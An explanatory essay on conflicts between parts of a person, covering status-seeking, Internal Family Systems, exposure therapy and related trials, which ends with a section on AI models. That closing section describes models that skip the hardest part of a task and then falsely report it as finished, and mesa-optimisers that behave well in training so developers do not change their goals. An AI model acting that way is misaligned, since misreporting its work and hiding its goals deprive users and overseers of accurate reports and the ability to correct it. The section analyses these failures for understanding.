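Someone agreed in a reply. A later commenter calls the writer Anna, so she was probably Anna Salamon, the colleague who had told Sotala why he was useful to Yudkowsky. She borrowed a comparison from Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute. A capitalist country that taxes at 10 per cent collects more in the long run than a communist one that supposedly takes everything, because an economy grows faster when people see work as a way to get what they want. Similarly, a person who partly satisfies their wish for status may eventually do more for the cause.

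The country in the comparison must have an economy more than ten times as large as the other's before it collects more in a year. If the two start out equal and only this one grows, at 3 per cent a year, that takes 78 years. A person's total effort needs to grow far less, because nobody proposes giving nine-tenths of it to status. Someone who forces himself to work ten hours a week, all for the cause, does less for it than someone who works thirty hours and spends half of them on looking good, since the second person still gives the cause fifteen hours.

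According to the reply, status motives have to learn that gaining status takes hard work, keeping promises and doing uncomfortable things. They also have to stop settling for a flattering self-image at the expense of results. The person can use the energy of these motives only if his brain expects the effort to bring happiness and recognition eventually.

When a reader asked how to seek prestige deliberately, Dai recommended looking for promising fields that few people have entered, and for work one does well compared with others. In college he thought he was a great programmer and would never have considered philosophy. He later decided that he was terrible at philosophy but that everyone else was too, so he might have more to offer there. He also warned against becoming a "status junkie", and admitted that he sometimes missed the time when he thought only curiosity drove him.

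Another reader proposed the opposite approach of making oneself so unattractive that trying to impress people would be pointless. A commenter who had seen someone try this said that it left the person stressed, resentful and desperate to avoid more shame, and no better at thinking about consequences. The commenter described status-seeking as a scale that runs from short-sighted attempts to protect one's self-image to long-term planning for recognition and power. A long-term planner like Napoleon would be a better ally than a drug addict who looks ten minutes ahead, so it seems better to help one's status-seeking parts plan further ahead.

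A third reader had regarded status-seeking as evil from an early age and tried never to do it. This reader became terribly passive, second-guessing every activity and giving up any that looked like showing off, unless there was a convincing reason why it was good. These are only anecdotes, and people who suppressed the wish for status without trouble would have had less reason to write about it.

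### Domination, compromise and integration

Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, distinguished three ways of dealing with a conflict in her 1925 lecture *Constructive Conflict*. In *domination* one side wins, in *compromise* each side gives something up, and in *integration* they find an arrangement that gives both what they want. In her example of integration, another reader in a small room in a Harvard library wanted the window open because he wanted more air, and she wanted it shut to keep the north wind off her. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting.

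The other reader wanted fresh air, and opening the window was his strategy for getting it. The two readers' goals were compatible even though their strategies conflicted. Follett therefore advised people in a conflict to break down their demands and look for the goals behind them. She thought compromises tend not to last, because each side later tries to get back what it gave up. She also accepted that some conflicts allow no integration, such as when two men want to marry the same woman.

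A person can also use domination, compromise or integration to settle a conflict between parts of himself. The overworked student used domination when he trained himself to feel guilty about resting. He would be compromising if he worked until eight every evening and then rested. To integrate, he would have to find out what goal the drive to overwork serves and give that drive a better way to reach it. Integration is harder here than in the library, where Follett could ask the other reader why he wanted the window open and had little reason to doubt his answer.

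### How the goal changes the settlement

The student's options depend on the goal of his drive for status. Suppose he has a status part and a purpose part, and the purpose part wants him to become capable of useful work. The table uses invented numbers to rate how well three ways of spending the year serve each part, with higher numbers being better.

| What he does | Status part, if it wants recognition | Status part, if it wants only to look busy | Purpose part |
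|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a double load and burns out | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Takes a normal load, rests and graduates on time | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Takes a normal load and a time-consuming, highly visible committee post | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the status part wants recognition, the normal load takes the student's status part from 2 to 4 and the purpose part from 1 to 4. Both gain, so neither has a reason to object once it expects that result. They disagreed only because one of them had a poor strategy.

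If the status part wants only to look busy, the same plan gives (1, 4). The status part is now worse off than with the double load, so we should expect it to resist, perhaps by making him feel lazy each time he closes his books. The committee post gives (3, 2), which is better than burnout for both parts, but the purpose part gets only half of what the normal load alone would give it.

The student may not know which kind of status part he has. Let r be the probability that it wants recognition, and suppose that a part which wants to look busy would always make him return to the double load. Choosing the normal load then gives the purpose part 4 with probability r and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3r on average. The committee post gives it 2 in either case, so the normal load is better for the purpose part whenever r is above one third. If a failed attempt takes only a few weeks, the normal load is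 worth trying at lower values of r too, since he can still join the committee afterwards.

Adding the two parts' numbers together would be a mistake. In the case of the part that wants to look busy, the normal load and the committee post both total 5, but only one of them is likely to last. There is also no scale for comparing a point of recognition with a point of usefulness. The calculation needs only each part's own ranking and what happens if one part refuses.

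A student who wrongly thinks he merely wants to look busy will spend years on committees and miss the (4, 4) outcome. If he makes the opposite mistake, he will keep returning to a sensible timetable that keeps failing, and will probably blame his willpower. If the overwork is pure habit, he has no status-seeking part to satisfy and should change whatever triggers the habit. Even then he may need to give in to it a little, to prevent worse overwork rather than out of fairness. Alexander, who compared unconscious drives to tornadoes, notes that fire services allow controlled burns to prevent larger fires.

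### Why a part may refuse a better plan

People often can't adopt a better plan even when it would serve every part. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala notes that many bad strategies are easy to correct. When someone points out that he could save time by doing his chores in a different order, he says "oh" and changes the order. He thinks change becomes difficult when it would mean overriding a *protector*, a part that developed to keep the person out of a situation that was once disastrous.

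His example is Eric, who grew up in a home where it was unsafe to disagree and so learned to say yes to everything. As an adult, Eric agrees to so much that he has no time for his own needs, but refusing still feels dangerous. A second protector therefore keeps him away from people who might ask him for something. Some still ask, so a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Eventually people stop asking him to do anything important. Each protector deals with trouble that the previous one caused or failed to prevent, and treating the exhaustion alone would leave Eric without his excuse.

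Sotala compares the brain's choice between actions to an auction in which many systems submit bids, and bids from systems concerned with serious dangers carry extra weight. The result is roughly a calculation of expected value. Suppose that refusing a request would give Eric a free evening worth 5, but a protector sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to a disaster worth −100. Refusing is then worth 5 − 10 = −5, so he says yes. Doubling the value of the free evening would only raise this to 10 − 10 = 0. But if experience lowered the protector's estimate of the chance of disaster to 2 per cent, refusing would be worth 5 − 2 = 3. On this account, letting Eric refuse a few small requests and see what happens is much more useful than telling him how nice it would be to have more time.

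When people complain that they know a change would be good but can't make it, Sotala says that some of their parts know this and others remain unconvinced. Like other explanations that appeal to parts, this one is informative only when it lets us predict something, such as that Eric will find it easier to refuse as his fear fades. Sotala also allows for ordinary habits, such as reaching for a phone when bored, and says that people need some slack in their lives to try anything new.

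It may be useful that parts are hard to overrule. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a passage from *The Society of Mind* by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Minsky was getting sleepy over a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working. He asked why he couldn't simply decide to stay awake, and answered that if the part of us that works could switch off sleep directly, we would soon wear ourselves out. The overworked student found an indirect way to do almost that when he used guilt to stop himself from resting.

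Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, puts more emphasis on how the parts treat one another. He imagines a person torn between giving more to charity and spending more on holidays with friends. Fear of seeming selfish may partly drive one side, and fear of not seeming cool may partly drive the other. If either side admits its fear, the other can use the admission against it, so both become defensive. Ngo thinks that what feels like reason criticising emotion is often one frightened part using arguments to control another. A person may call himself worthless for not working, and soon he flinches at the thought of work and needs harsher criticism to get started. Ngo thinks people force themselves to do things far too much because it works in the short term, though he does not conclude that they should never do it.

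Both writers expect a part to change when it gets good evidence that what it fears won't happen. Ngo adds that the evidence may not help if it comes as an attack. One could test this by giving two groups of procrastinators the same facts about their fears, then asking one group to repeat the facts as self-criticism and the other as reassurance. If only the facts matter, both groups should improve equally.

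### Internal Family Systems and Internal Double Crux

Richard Schwartz, an American family therapist, began developing Internal Family Systems (IFS) in the 1980s. Appamada's *Assumptions of the IFS Model*, a short guide to the method, lists among its assumptions that every part has a positive intention. The aim is to help a part out of an extreme role, not to get rid of it. The person's *Self*, a calm and curious state that the model assumes everyone has, should lead the parts and take account of what they want.

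A session usually starts with a feeling or an urge. The student might choose the guilt he feels when he rests, and notice where in his body he feels it. The therapist then asks how he feels towards the guilt. If he says he hates it, the therapist treats the hatred as another part and asks it to step back, and they repeat this until he is mainly curious. The student then asks the guilt what it is trying to do for him and what it fears would happen if it stopped. The answer that comes to him may be that people would find out he was worthless.

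Such an answer usually leads to an *exile*, a part that carries a painful memory or feeling the protectors keep out of his awareness. If the protector agrees, the student turns to the memory, perhaps of a parent who praised him only for good marks, and imagines giving his younger self the support he lacked. He then imagines letting go of the belief he took from that experience, which the method calls a *burden*. Finally, he asks the guilt whether it still needs to do its old job. If all goes well, it might agree to remind him of deadlines instead.

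Like Follett, the therapist looks for what lies behind a demand, but the therapist partly assumes the answer in advance. Suppose the student finds that a part wants only to look busy. The therapist would probably suggest that looking busy is a way to get something else, such as safety from criticism. That may be true, but a client who keeps asking what a part *really* wants will eventually reach a goal that nobody could object to. If the student does want safety from criticism, he should care less about looking busy among people who never criticise him.

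*Internal Double Crux*, a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops, treats the conflict more like a disagreement about facts. It adapts a method in which two people who disagree look for a *double crux*, a claim on which both their views depend, so that settling it would change one person's mind. The internal version starts with something a person thinks he ought to do but isn't doing. He gives each side a name it would accept, and starts with the side that feels more urgent. That side explains what it cares about and what it expects to happen. The other side has to find something true in this before it replies. They take turns, and the person checks whether each statement feels right and rewords it if not. When the two sides agree about the facts, he imagines a specific plan and notices whether either side still objects.

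One side of the student might say that he must take the double load because every hour of study counts, while the other says that he learns nothing after dinner. Each side's advice depends on whether he learns anything in those late hours, so he could test himself on what he studied in the afternoon and at night. This method can work even if neither side means well, as long as they disagree about something they could check. It would help little if one side wanted the double load simply because it enjoyed looking busy.

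Both methods share a weakness, which is that a person may be inventing a part rather than listening to one. Ngo, who favours Internal Family Systems, is not sure there is a clear line between the two, and he recommends trusting the part's answers only as far as they prove productive. Trials would be needed to find out whether the sessions help people.

### Finding loopholes

One commenter under *The curse of identity* said that he tried to channel his drive for status into useful things instead of trying to stop seeking it. Another replied that he was in effect passing laws for himself, and that his subconscious would find loopholes. For example, the student might decide to seek recognition by graduating on time. If he tells his friends about his sensible new timetable and they admire him for it, he gets the recognition in the first week of term, before he has graduated.

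A loophole exists when there is an easier way to get the reward than doing the work. In a discussion of Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), a reader with the username cousin_it predicted from the theory that people's conscious aims serve mainly to impress others that people should procrastinate less when reaching the goal impresses others but working towards it doesn't. He looked at his own life and wasn't sure the prediction was true. Alexander mentioned Vassar's complaint that many people volunteered to help the Singularity Institute but few did the projects he then gave them. This fits the prediction, but it would be better evidence if we knew how many volunteers finish when they get credit only for finished work.

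The student could close the most obvious loophole by keeping his timetable to himself and telling people once he has passed. Someone who needs encouragement along the way could choose a listener who will ask about results. But recognition for results can have loopholes too, such as easy courses with impressive names. A part that wants the admiration of well-informed people has fewer ways to cheat, because such people are harder to fool.

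PJ Eby described a loophole that would remain whichever listener was chosen. In his experience, people often give up self-help techniques that work and can't say why. He thinks they "mysteriously forget" a technique when their brains connect it with progress towards a goal they don't want. If so, a person who keeps evading a well-designed plan should reconsider what the part wants before adding more rules, because the evasion makes it more likely that the part ranks the outcomes as in the "look busy" column.

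### Helping a part that may turn against the person

A capable ally is useful as long as he shares your goals, and the same may be true of a capable part of an agent. In 1795 the French government used General Bonaparte to put down a royalist revolt in Paris, and four years later he overthrew the government.

Suppose the student's plan succeeds and he graduates with some reputation. A television company then offers him a job as a pundit, which is worth 6 to the status part and nothing to the purpose part. He would never have received the offer if the status part had remained incompetent. Both parts had agreed on the sensible plan, worth 4 to each, because the only alternative was burnout. The status part's greater skill has now created an option on which they disagree.

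Dai had described this danger in an earlier essay, *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, which divides an agent into an unconscious *master* and a conscious *slave*. The master wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly, but it can give the slave pleasure and pain and change what the slave values. The slave decides what the agent does and says, and knows nothing about the master. It might love number theory for years because the master expects mathematics to bring status. Then the master changes the slave's values, and the slave suddenly sees abstract mathematics as a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy.

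In this model, an agent can honestly say that it wants power only to help others. Once the agent's power is secure, the master no longer needs the altruism and may remove it. If such a person learned to pursue status and the cause together, they would serve the cause while gaining status and then lose interest in it.

The model is deliberately simple, and readers found faults in it. One argued that if the master could choose when to cause pain, it would not do so under torture, where the pain gains it nothing. The same reader thought mathematics a very unlikely route to status, because people put so much talent into it and so few become famous. A love of mathematics could instead be a by-product of a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever a society encourages. The model also assumes that the master is a good strategist, but Dai later said that Sotala's drive for prestige was a poor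 strategist. The warning about power applies mainly to people whose drives have become competent, and his advice would make them competent.

A commenter under *The curse of identity* opposed any deal with the drive for status because he would not want Satan as an ally, even if he trusted himself not to be corrupted. Another objected that satisfying the wish for status strengthens it, whereas eating reduces hunger. He thought people should therefore avoid situations that arouse the wish, such as leading a political party. Neither he nor Salamon offered evidence about whether recognition makes people want more of it. A person could get some evidence by noticing whether, after a success, he works more calmly or checks more often who has praised him.

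The 2026 post *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a sequel to the post about Alice and the prestigious university, suggests that even a losing part can keep some power. Bob wants to be a good vegan and a good member of his family. These wishes usually don't conflict, since one matters when he is shopping and the other when he visits his parents. Then his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. If he eats it, he feels guilty about the animals until he gives money to an animal charity. If he refuses, he may make up for it by being especially grateful and kind. Each wish gains influence by being hard to ignore. But Bob could also decide that his family are disappointing people anyway, and the wish to please them would then permanently lose some of its power.

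A comment on the post considers someone who got drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. The part of them that wants to be productive has a reason to prevent the next party, and the part that wants to drink cares too little about the future to resist. The far-sighted part should therefore win in the end, but the commenter suggests that it often doesn't, partly because the other one becomes far-sighted too, for instance when partying becomes part of someone's identity and social image.

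The comment shows a drawback of teaching a short-sighted drive to plan. A drive that aims only at the next ten minutes is little help, but it is easy to restrain. A student who wastes his evenings online can simply leave his laptop at the library. With a far-sighted drive for status, he would find a good reason to take it home. It makes sense to teach a part to plan when its goal is compatible with the person's other goals, and to be more careful when its success could bring them into conflict. One reader of Sotala's essay suggested joining communities that award status for doing the right thing, which would make the pundit's job less attractive. Another asked how many such communities a person could belong to, and how many of them keep to their purpose.

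### Who decides?

All this advice takes the side of the part that wants to do useful work. muflax had asked why anyone should side with the student who complains about not studying, when another part of him is bored and hates the work. Dai raised the same question about his model and considered three answers. If we look at the agent as a whole, the master's values seem to be the real ones, and the slave's love of mathematics is only a means to them. If only conscious beings matter morally, we should follow the slave, but then the answer depends on which values it holds that day. The third answer is a compromise between the two, though Dai wasn't sure he understood the reasons for it.

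The two parts have a practical reason to cooperate, since neither can manage without the other. Vassar described his own mind as a forum in which agents negotiate trades that benefit all of them. But the terms of a trade reflect each side's bargaining power, so the parts' need to cooperate doesn't show that the terms are good for the person.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard rejects the idea that a person has to take sides between reason and passion. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she describes the Combat Model of the soul, in which the two fight and the person acts on whichever wins. She objects that this leaves no role for the person. If someone is only the place where the fight happens, the result isn't something they have done. If they step in to choose the winner, they need some basis for the choice.

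She prefers the Constitution Model, which she takes from Plato's comparison of a soul with a city. A city acts when its citizens follow a procedure for making decisions. Someone proposes a course of action, the rulers decide on it, and others carry it out. In a person, appetite makes the proposals and reason decides whether to act on them. The arrangement between the two constitutes the person, who is not the same as either. A thirsty man who decides not to drink bad water has turned down a proposal, as a city might, rather than lost a battle with himself.

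Korsgaard uses the story of Jeremy, a student who sits down to prepare for an exam, to show what happens without such an arrangement. He feels restless and goes for a walk. On the way he sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in. Before he finds it, he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, and the headache keeps him from studying. He acts on each impulse in turn and satisfies none of them. This partly answers muflax, because Jeremy has a problem whichever part of him we sympathise with.

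In Korsgaard's model, overruling a part need not mean dominating it. If the student considers his drive for status, finds that it is only a drive to look busy, and decides not to act on it, he has used his authority properly. The Self in Internal Family Systems has a similar role, but Korsgaard does not need to assume that every proposal has a good intention. Her model explains who should decide but gives less help with what to decide, because someone who always follows the correct procedure can still be badly informed.

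The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000) that the overruled part sometimes has the better reasons. Her example is Emily, who has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. The work doesn't use her talents, it requires others that she lacks, and the people who are happy there are very unlike her. These are good reasons to leave, and they make her unhappy, but she has never put them together. If she leaves on an impulse, she will think she is being irrational. Arpaly thinks leaving would be more rational than staying, because Emily's feelings respond to her reasons and her considered judgement has left them out.

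Arpaly's argument depends on what causes Emily's unhappiness, and does not claim that feelings are usually right. The unhappiness is probably evidence about the course if it eases on days when the work suits her and returns when it doesn't, but it is very weak evidence if she would feel the same in any demanding job. Emily could find out which is true by spending a month in a different laboratory, or a summer doing other work.

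The overworked student should ask the same question about his wish to rest. He treated it as laziness and trained himself to override it with guilt, but the wish grew stronger as he became exhausted and would presumably have weakened if he had slept. It was a better guide to how many courses he could take than either his drive for status or his wish to be useful.

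## Does helping a part work better than overruling it?

The overworked student used guilt to overrule his wish to rest, and he burned out, but one case can't show whether overruling a part usually fails. To find out, researchers could recruit 350 students who want to hand in their essays on time but keep putting them off because starting makes them anxious. Half would practise forcing themselves to start, whatever they felt. The other half would work out what the delay does for them, such as sparing them an hour of anxiety, and practise a better way to get the same benefit, such as showing a rough first page to a friendly tutor. Both groups would need equally sympathetic teachers for the same number of hours, because attention alone makes many people feel better.

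The researchers would also have to follow the students for about a year, since forcing oneself may work for a fortnight and then stop working. A student might hand in every essay but start drinking to calm his nerves, so as well as counting essays, the researchers should measure anxiety and check whether students have found new ways to escape it.

The figure of 350 comes from a standard calculation: a trial with 175 people in each group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. For men's height it is about seven centimetres, so 0.3 standard deviations is about two centimetres. Two sensible methods could easily differ by 0.3 standard deviations or less.

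### Trials of Internal Family Systems

Internal Family Systems, in which people ask their parts what each is trying to do, resembles the second method. Its trials have had far fewer than 350 participants, and they compare it with other kinds of help, not with self-restraint.

Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, studied 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Richard Schwartz, who created the therapy, co-wrote the paper. They assigned 39 patients to nine months of group therapy and mailed educational material to the other 40. At the end, the therapy group did better than the other group by about half a standard deviation on overall pain and slightly more on physical function. A year later, its members still reported less joint pain, fewer symptoms of depression and more self-compassion, by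 roughly 0.6 standard deviations each. Improvements in anxiety, confidence in their own abilities and disease activity did not last.

Rheumatologists assessed disease activity without knowing which arm of the trial a patient was in. Patients rated all the outcomes that showed lasting improvement, and they knew whether they had spent nine months in a group or received leaflets. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of talking to parts from the effect of regular company and attention.

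Two later trials used stronger comparisons. *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet’s New Favorite Therapy* (McAllen, 2025) describes one of them, a 2016 pilot with 37 female college students who had symptoms of depression. Their symptoms declined, but Internal Family Systems did not do significantly better or worse than established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The pilot excluded anyone with an eating disorder, a past suicide attempt or current thoughts of suicide, so we can learn little from it about severe depression.

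Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to the therapy or to a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Each programme had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Patients in the therapy group attended more group sessions and were more satisfied with them. Symptoms fell substantially in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

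These results count against a very large advantage for Internal Family Systems over other structured help, but they don't prove that the treatments are equally good. A trial with 60 people will usually detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and one with 37 people only differences of about 0.9 or more.

Several other studies had no comparison group. The sister foundation of Schwartz's institute funded one of them, a trauma pilot led by Hilary Hodgdon, according to IFS Institute's *Internal Family Systems (IFS) Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)*. Another, *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (2025), had ten participants. People often seek treatment when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat anyway, so such studies can show that patients will accept a therapy but not how well it works. An official of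 the American Psychological Association told McAllen that the therapy needed much more research before the association could make a recommendation about its effectiveness.

### Feeling better and being right about parts

A therapy can help people even if its theory is wrong. In the arthritis trial, patients asked their pain what it wanted. Schwartz later wrote that some parts using the pain gave answers such as "We're going to cripple you so you can't keep doing this". The patients had been looking after everyone except themselves, and such an answer may well have persuaded them to rest. But rheumatoid arthritis occurs when the immune system attacks the joints, which can be explained without parts. If a part had been driving the disease, satisfying it should have reduced disease activity permanently, but there was no lasting improvement. The weaker claim that a part only took advantage of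 existing pain is harder to test.

Joss's trial raises a similar doubt, because the patients in the nature programme also largely recovered without learning what their parts intended.

In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes during the therapy by giving questionnaires to 30 patients with PTSD before and after the same 16-week programme, this time without a comparison group. Symptoms fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, and tended to fall most in patients who became more compassionate towards themselves and better able to step back from their thoughts. Ally and colleagues explain that patients reach this compassion by coming to understand that every part has good intentions. However, the questionnaires did not test whether the parts' intentions were good. A man who hates himself for procrastinating will probably feel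 kinder towards himself if he believes that it is protecting him, whether or not it is.

Schwartz insists that parts are real and not metaphors, but not all therapists who use his method agree. One who replied to Alexander in *What Is Going On In IFS?* described the method as mostly attending to bodily feelings, with about a fifth of it role-play. The same therapist knew a man who visits his healed parts every day like neighbours, and another who thinks of himself as a ball of clay, pinching off a part when he needs one and rolling it back in afterwards. When Alexander looks inward for a part, he mostly gets random syllables or, surprisingly often, a tiger. If people differ this much in what they find, an answer from a part is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

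An experiment could separate the two questions. Half of the clients would work with the intention they discovered in a session, and the other half with an equally kind intention that the therapist picked from a list. If both halves improved equally, the kindness of the intention would explain the improvement. If the discovered intentions helped more, and also predicted when the unwanted behaviour would stop, that would be good evidence for the theory.

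### False memories and other harms

Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, counted 45,764 therapists on one American directory who mentioned using Internal Family Systems therapy, and argued that its use went beyond what the evidence supported. Studies of the therapy have excluded people with psychosis, but Brownstone and colleagues had seen therapists in hospitals and private practice apparently using it with such patients. They fear that encouraging someone to split into parts could be disorganising if that person already has trouble telling what is real. They base this concern on clinical observation, since no trial has measured the risk.

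The most serious accusations concern Castlewood, a residential centre in Missouri for people with eating disorders, where many therapists used the method. Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* (2026) recounts the case of Elizabeth, a teenager who went there in 2011. The account comes from Corbett's magazine investigation, *The Therapy That Can Break You*. After four months, Elizabeth was saying that her father and his friends had sexually assaulted her since she was four. At a court hearing she appeared to act out different characters, whom she called managers, firefighters and protectors, the method's names for parts. Staff had reportedly led many other patients to believe they had been sexually assaulted, and some to believe they had been involved in satanic cults. There was no evidence of these events, but families had already broken apart.

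Schwartz was a consultant and staff trainer at Castlewood and took part in some sessions with patients. The IFS Institute, which he founded, replied in its *Response to New York Magazine Article* that the alleged conduct at Castlewood was contrary to the method's principles, that the method does not treat uncorroborated recovered memories as fact, and that none of the lawsuits named him.

Even if Castlewood misused the method, this kind of session carries a known risk of false memories. The psychologist Michael Yapko, who studied the recovered-memory cases of the 1990s, says that using hypnosis to retrieve memories makes people recall more false things and feel surer of them. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, nearly a quarter of participants came to believe in a childhood event that the researchers had made up. A client who waits for an image to appear, and then treats it as a part's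 memory, could make the same mistake. For this reason, one of the therapists who wrote to Alexander never puts clients into a trance.

It is unclear how common such harm is. Ally and colleagues recorded no adverse events among their 30 patients, but a harm that affects one patient in ten might not appear in a group that size.

### Letting a fear find out

*Exposure therapy* corrects a part's strategy without asking the part what it wants. The patient approaches a feared situation and stays long enough to see whether the expected disaster happens. The man who grips his supermarket trolley for fear of fainting would walk round the shop with his hands at his sides. The part could keep its goal of keeping him upright, but it would learn that he doesn't need the trolley for that. The therapist needs to know only what the part predicts, and the man can test the prediction himself.

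Exposure seems to help even without a therapist present. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (2026) combined 169 trials of apps. Apps that had people face feared situations reduced anxiety by about 0.3 standard deviations more than apps that didn't, and the difference was even larger for imagined exposure. Keeping a journal was not clearly associated with improvement in anxiety. However, these comparisons are between different apps, and those that include exposure may also be better in other ways.

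If exposure works by providing evidence, it should work less well when patients can explain the absence of a disaster in another way. Patients who know they could have escaped, for example, have not fully tested whether they needed to. Powers, Smits and Telch, in *Disentangling the Effects of Safety-Behavior Utilization*, tested this prediction with 72 people who were afraid of enclosed spaces. Some had exposure alone, some had exposure with safety behaviours available, and some used safety behaviours during exposure. The rest had a placebo treatment or stayed on a waiting list. Having safety behaviours available reduced the benefit of exposure about as much as using them did.

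Other trials have found smaller effects or none. Hood, Antony and colleagues, in *Effects of safety behaviors on fear reduction during exposure*, had 43 people face a spider with or without safety behaviours. Fear fell substantially and by similar amounts in both groups, and those with safety behaviours approached the spider sooner. A week later, that group had lost a little of its progress in getting close. Meulders and colleagues (2016), in *The use of safety seeking behavior in exposure based treatments*, pooled the available trials. Removing safety behaviours improved the results of exposure by 0.31 standard deviations on average, and adding them worsened the results by 0.13, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

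Some people can be harmed even when the average effect is near zero. *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues) found that about a quarter of volunteers who protected themselves from a harmless signal came to expect more danger from it, while almost nobody in the control group did.

What the behaviour hides probably also matters. Thick gloves may bring someone close enough to a spider to learn that it doesn't attack. But the trolley gives the man a reason to discount every visit on which he stays on his feet. *The reduction of fear of movement related pain* describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Volunteers who had learned to fear a movement pressed a button while the fear was fading. If they had pressed it to prevent pain, the fear later returned, but less of it returned if they had pressed the same button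 to earn a reward.

Relying on a therapist can become a safety behaviour too. In *Making Sense of Non-Response* (2026), researchers interviewed people whose obsessive-compulsive disorder had not responded to an intensive course of exposure. One participant had not felt afraid during the exercises because they felt safe with the therapist. That person may have learned only that the feared situation is harmless when a therapist is there.

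Exposure combines helping a part with overruling it. The man has to overrule his urge to grip the trolley, but only until he learns that gripping is unnecessary. If he held his hands at his sides but told himself that he had been lucky again, he would restrain himself without learning anything. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, reviewed the mixed evidence and advised therapists to phase safety behaviours out. For example, the man might hold the trolley with one hand for a week before letting go.

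### Resisting temptation or meeting less of it

A fear involves a prediction that can turn out to be false, and exposure can correct it. Exposure has little to correct when a student wants to look at his phone while he works, because he is usually right that he would enjoy it.

Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017), in *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, followed 159 university students pursuing personal goals. For a week, the students reported during the day whether they felt tempted and whether they were resisting. At the end of term, the students who experienced more temptation had made less progress on their goals, partly because temptation left them feeling drained. How much effort they put into resisting made no detectable difference.

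The study did not assign anyone to resist or avoid temptation. Students who felt tempted less often may have liked their goals more, in which case their parts were hardly in conflict. Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2016) dealt with this problem in *A Stitch in Time* by assigning strategies at random. They asked some high-school students to change their surroundings to keep temptation out of reach, for example by putting a phone away before studying. Others were asked to resist temptation by willpower when it arose, and a third group was given no strategy. Over the following week, the students who changed their surroundings were the most likely to meet their study goals. In a second experiment, college students who changed their surroundings also did better, partly because they felt less tempted.

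Changing the situation is a gentle way to overrule a part because it avoids a struggle, but it doesn't give the part anything. If the student looked at his phone because he was bored, he may be glad to have finished the essay sooner. If he looked at it to relieve his anxiety about the essay, he will still be anxious with the phone in another room, and may start tidying his desk instead. One week is too short to find out how often one distraction replaces another in this way.

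### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies taught some people to overrule a part and others with the same conflict to give it a better strategy, then followed both groups for a year. Duckworth's experiment comes closest, but both of her strategies were ways of defeating the temptation. The trials of Internal Family Systems tested helping a part, but had no comparison group that practised restraint.

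The evidence is therefore most useful when a part's strategy depends on a testable prediction. If the student overworks because he fears falling behind if he rests, he could take every Sunday off for a month and see whether his marks suffer. He should not make up the time on Saturday night, or he will credit the extra hours with saving his marks. If he overworks to be admired, no trial has yet shown whether he should resist that drive or find more sensible ways to satisfy it.

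## What goal should be inferred when an AI system behaves badly or ineptly?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now carry out long jobs on their own. Sometimes a model skips the hardest part of a job, then reports that everything is done. A developer who wants to correct this has to consider the same three explanations as the overworked student's tutor. The model may have a different goal, such as getting a high mark from whoever checks the work. It may be trying to finish the job but be wrong about what that takes. Or it may have no goal at that point, and end with a confident summary because training made this a reflex.

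Any of these could result from the way developers train models. A model first learns to predict text. In *reinforcement learning*, developers then give it tasks, and a *grader* (usually another program) scores each attempt. Training strengthens whatever in the model led to high scores. If the grader doesn't detect that the hardest part of a task is missing, unfinished work with a confident summary scores as high as finished work.

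The explanations make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

| What changes | It wants a high mark | It wants to finish but misjudges the job | It has a reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user spells out what counts as finished | Does the missing part if someone might check | Does the missing part | Writes much the same summary |
| It learns that graders reward admitting gaps | Admits the gaps | Admits only the gaps it has noticed, as before | Writes much the same summary |
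| It learns that nobody will grade the work | Stops bothering | Keeps trying | Writes much the same summary |

These are pure cases, and a real model may be a mixture.

### Why the same training fits several motives

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the standard version of the worry about unintended goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to reach a goal. They called such a program a *mesa-optimiser*. Because training responds only to behaviour, the program could have any goal that produces high scores during training. They were especially concerned about a program that understands its situation and behaves well in training so that developers do not change its goal.

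Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Its goal may have been to reach the end of the level, or it may only have learned to run right.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a model as a collection of patterns, much like a person's parts, rather than assuming it has a single goal. Each pattern promotes certain actions in certain situations, and it gains influence if those actions earn reward.

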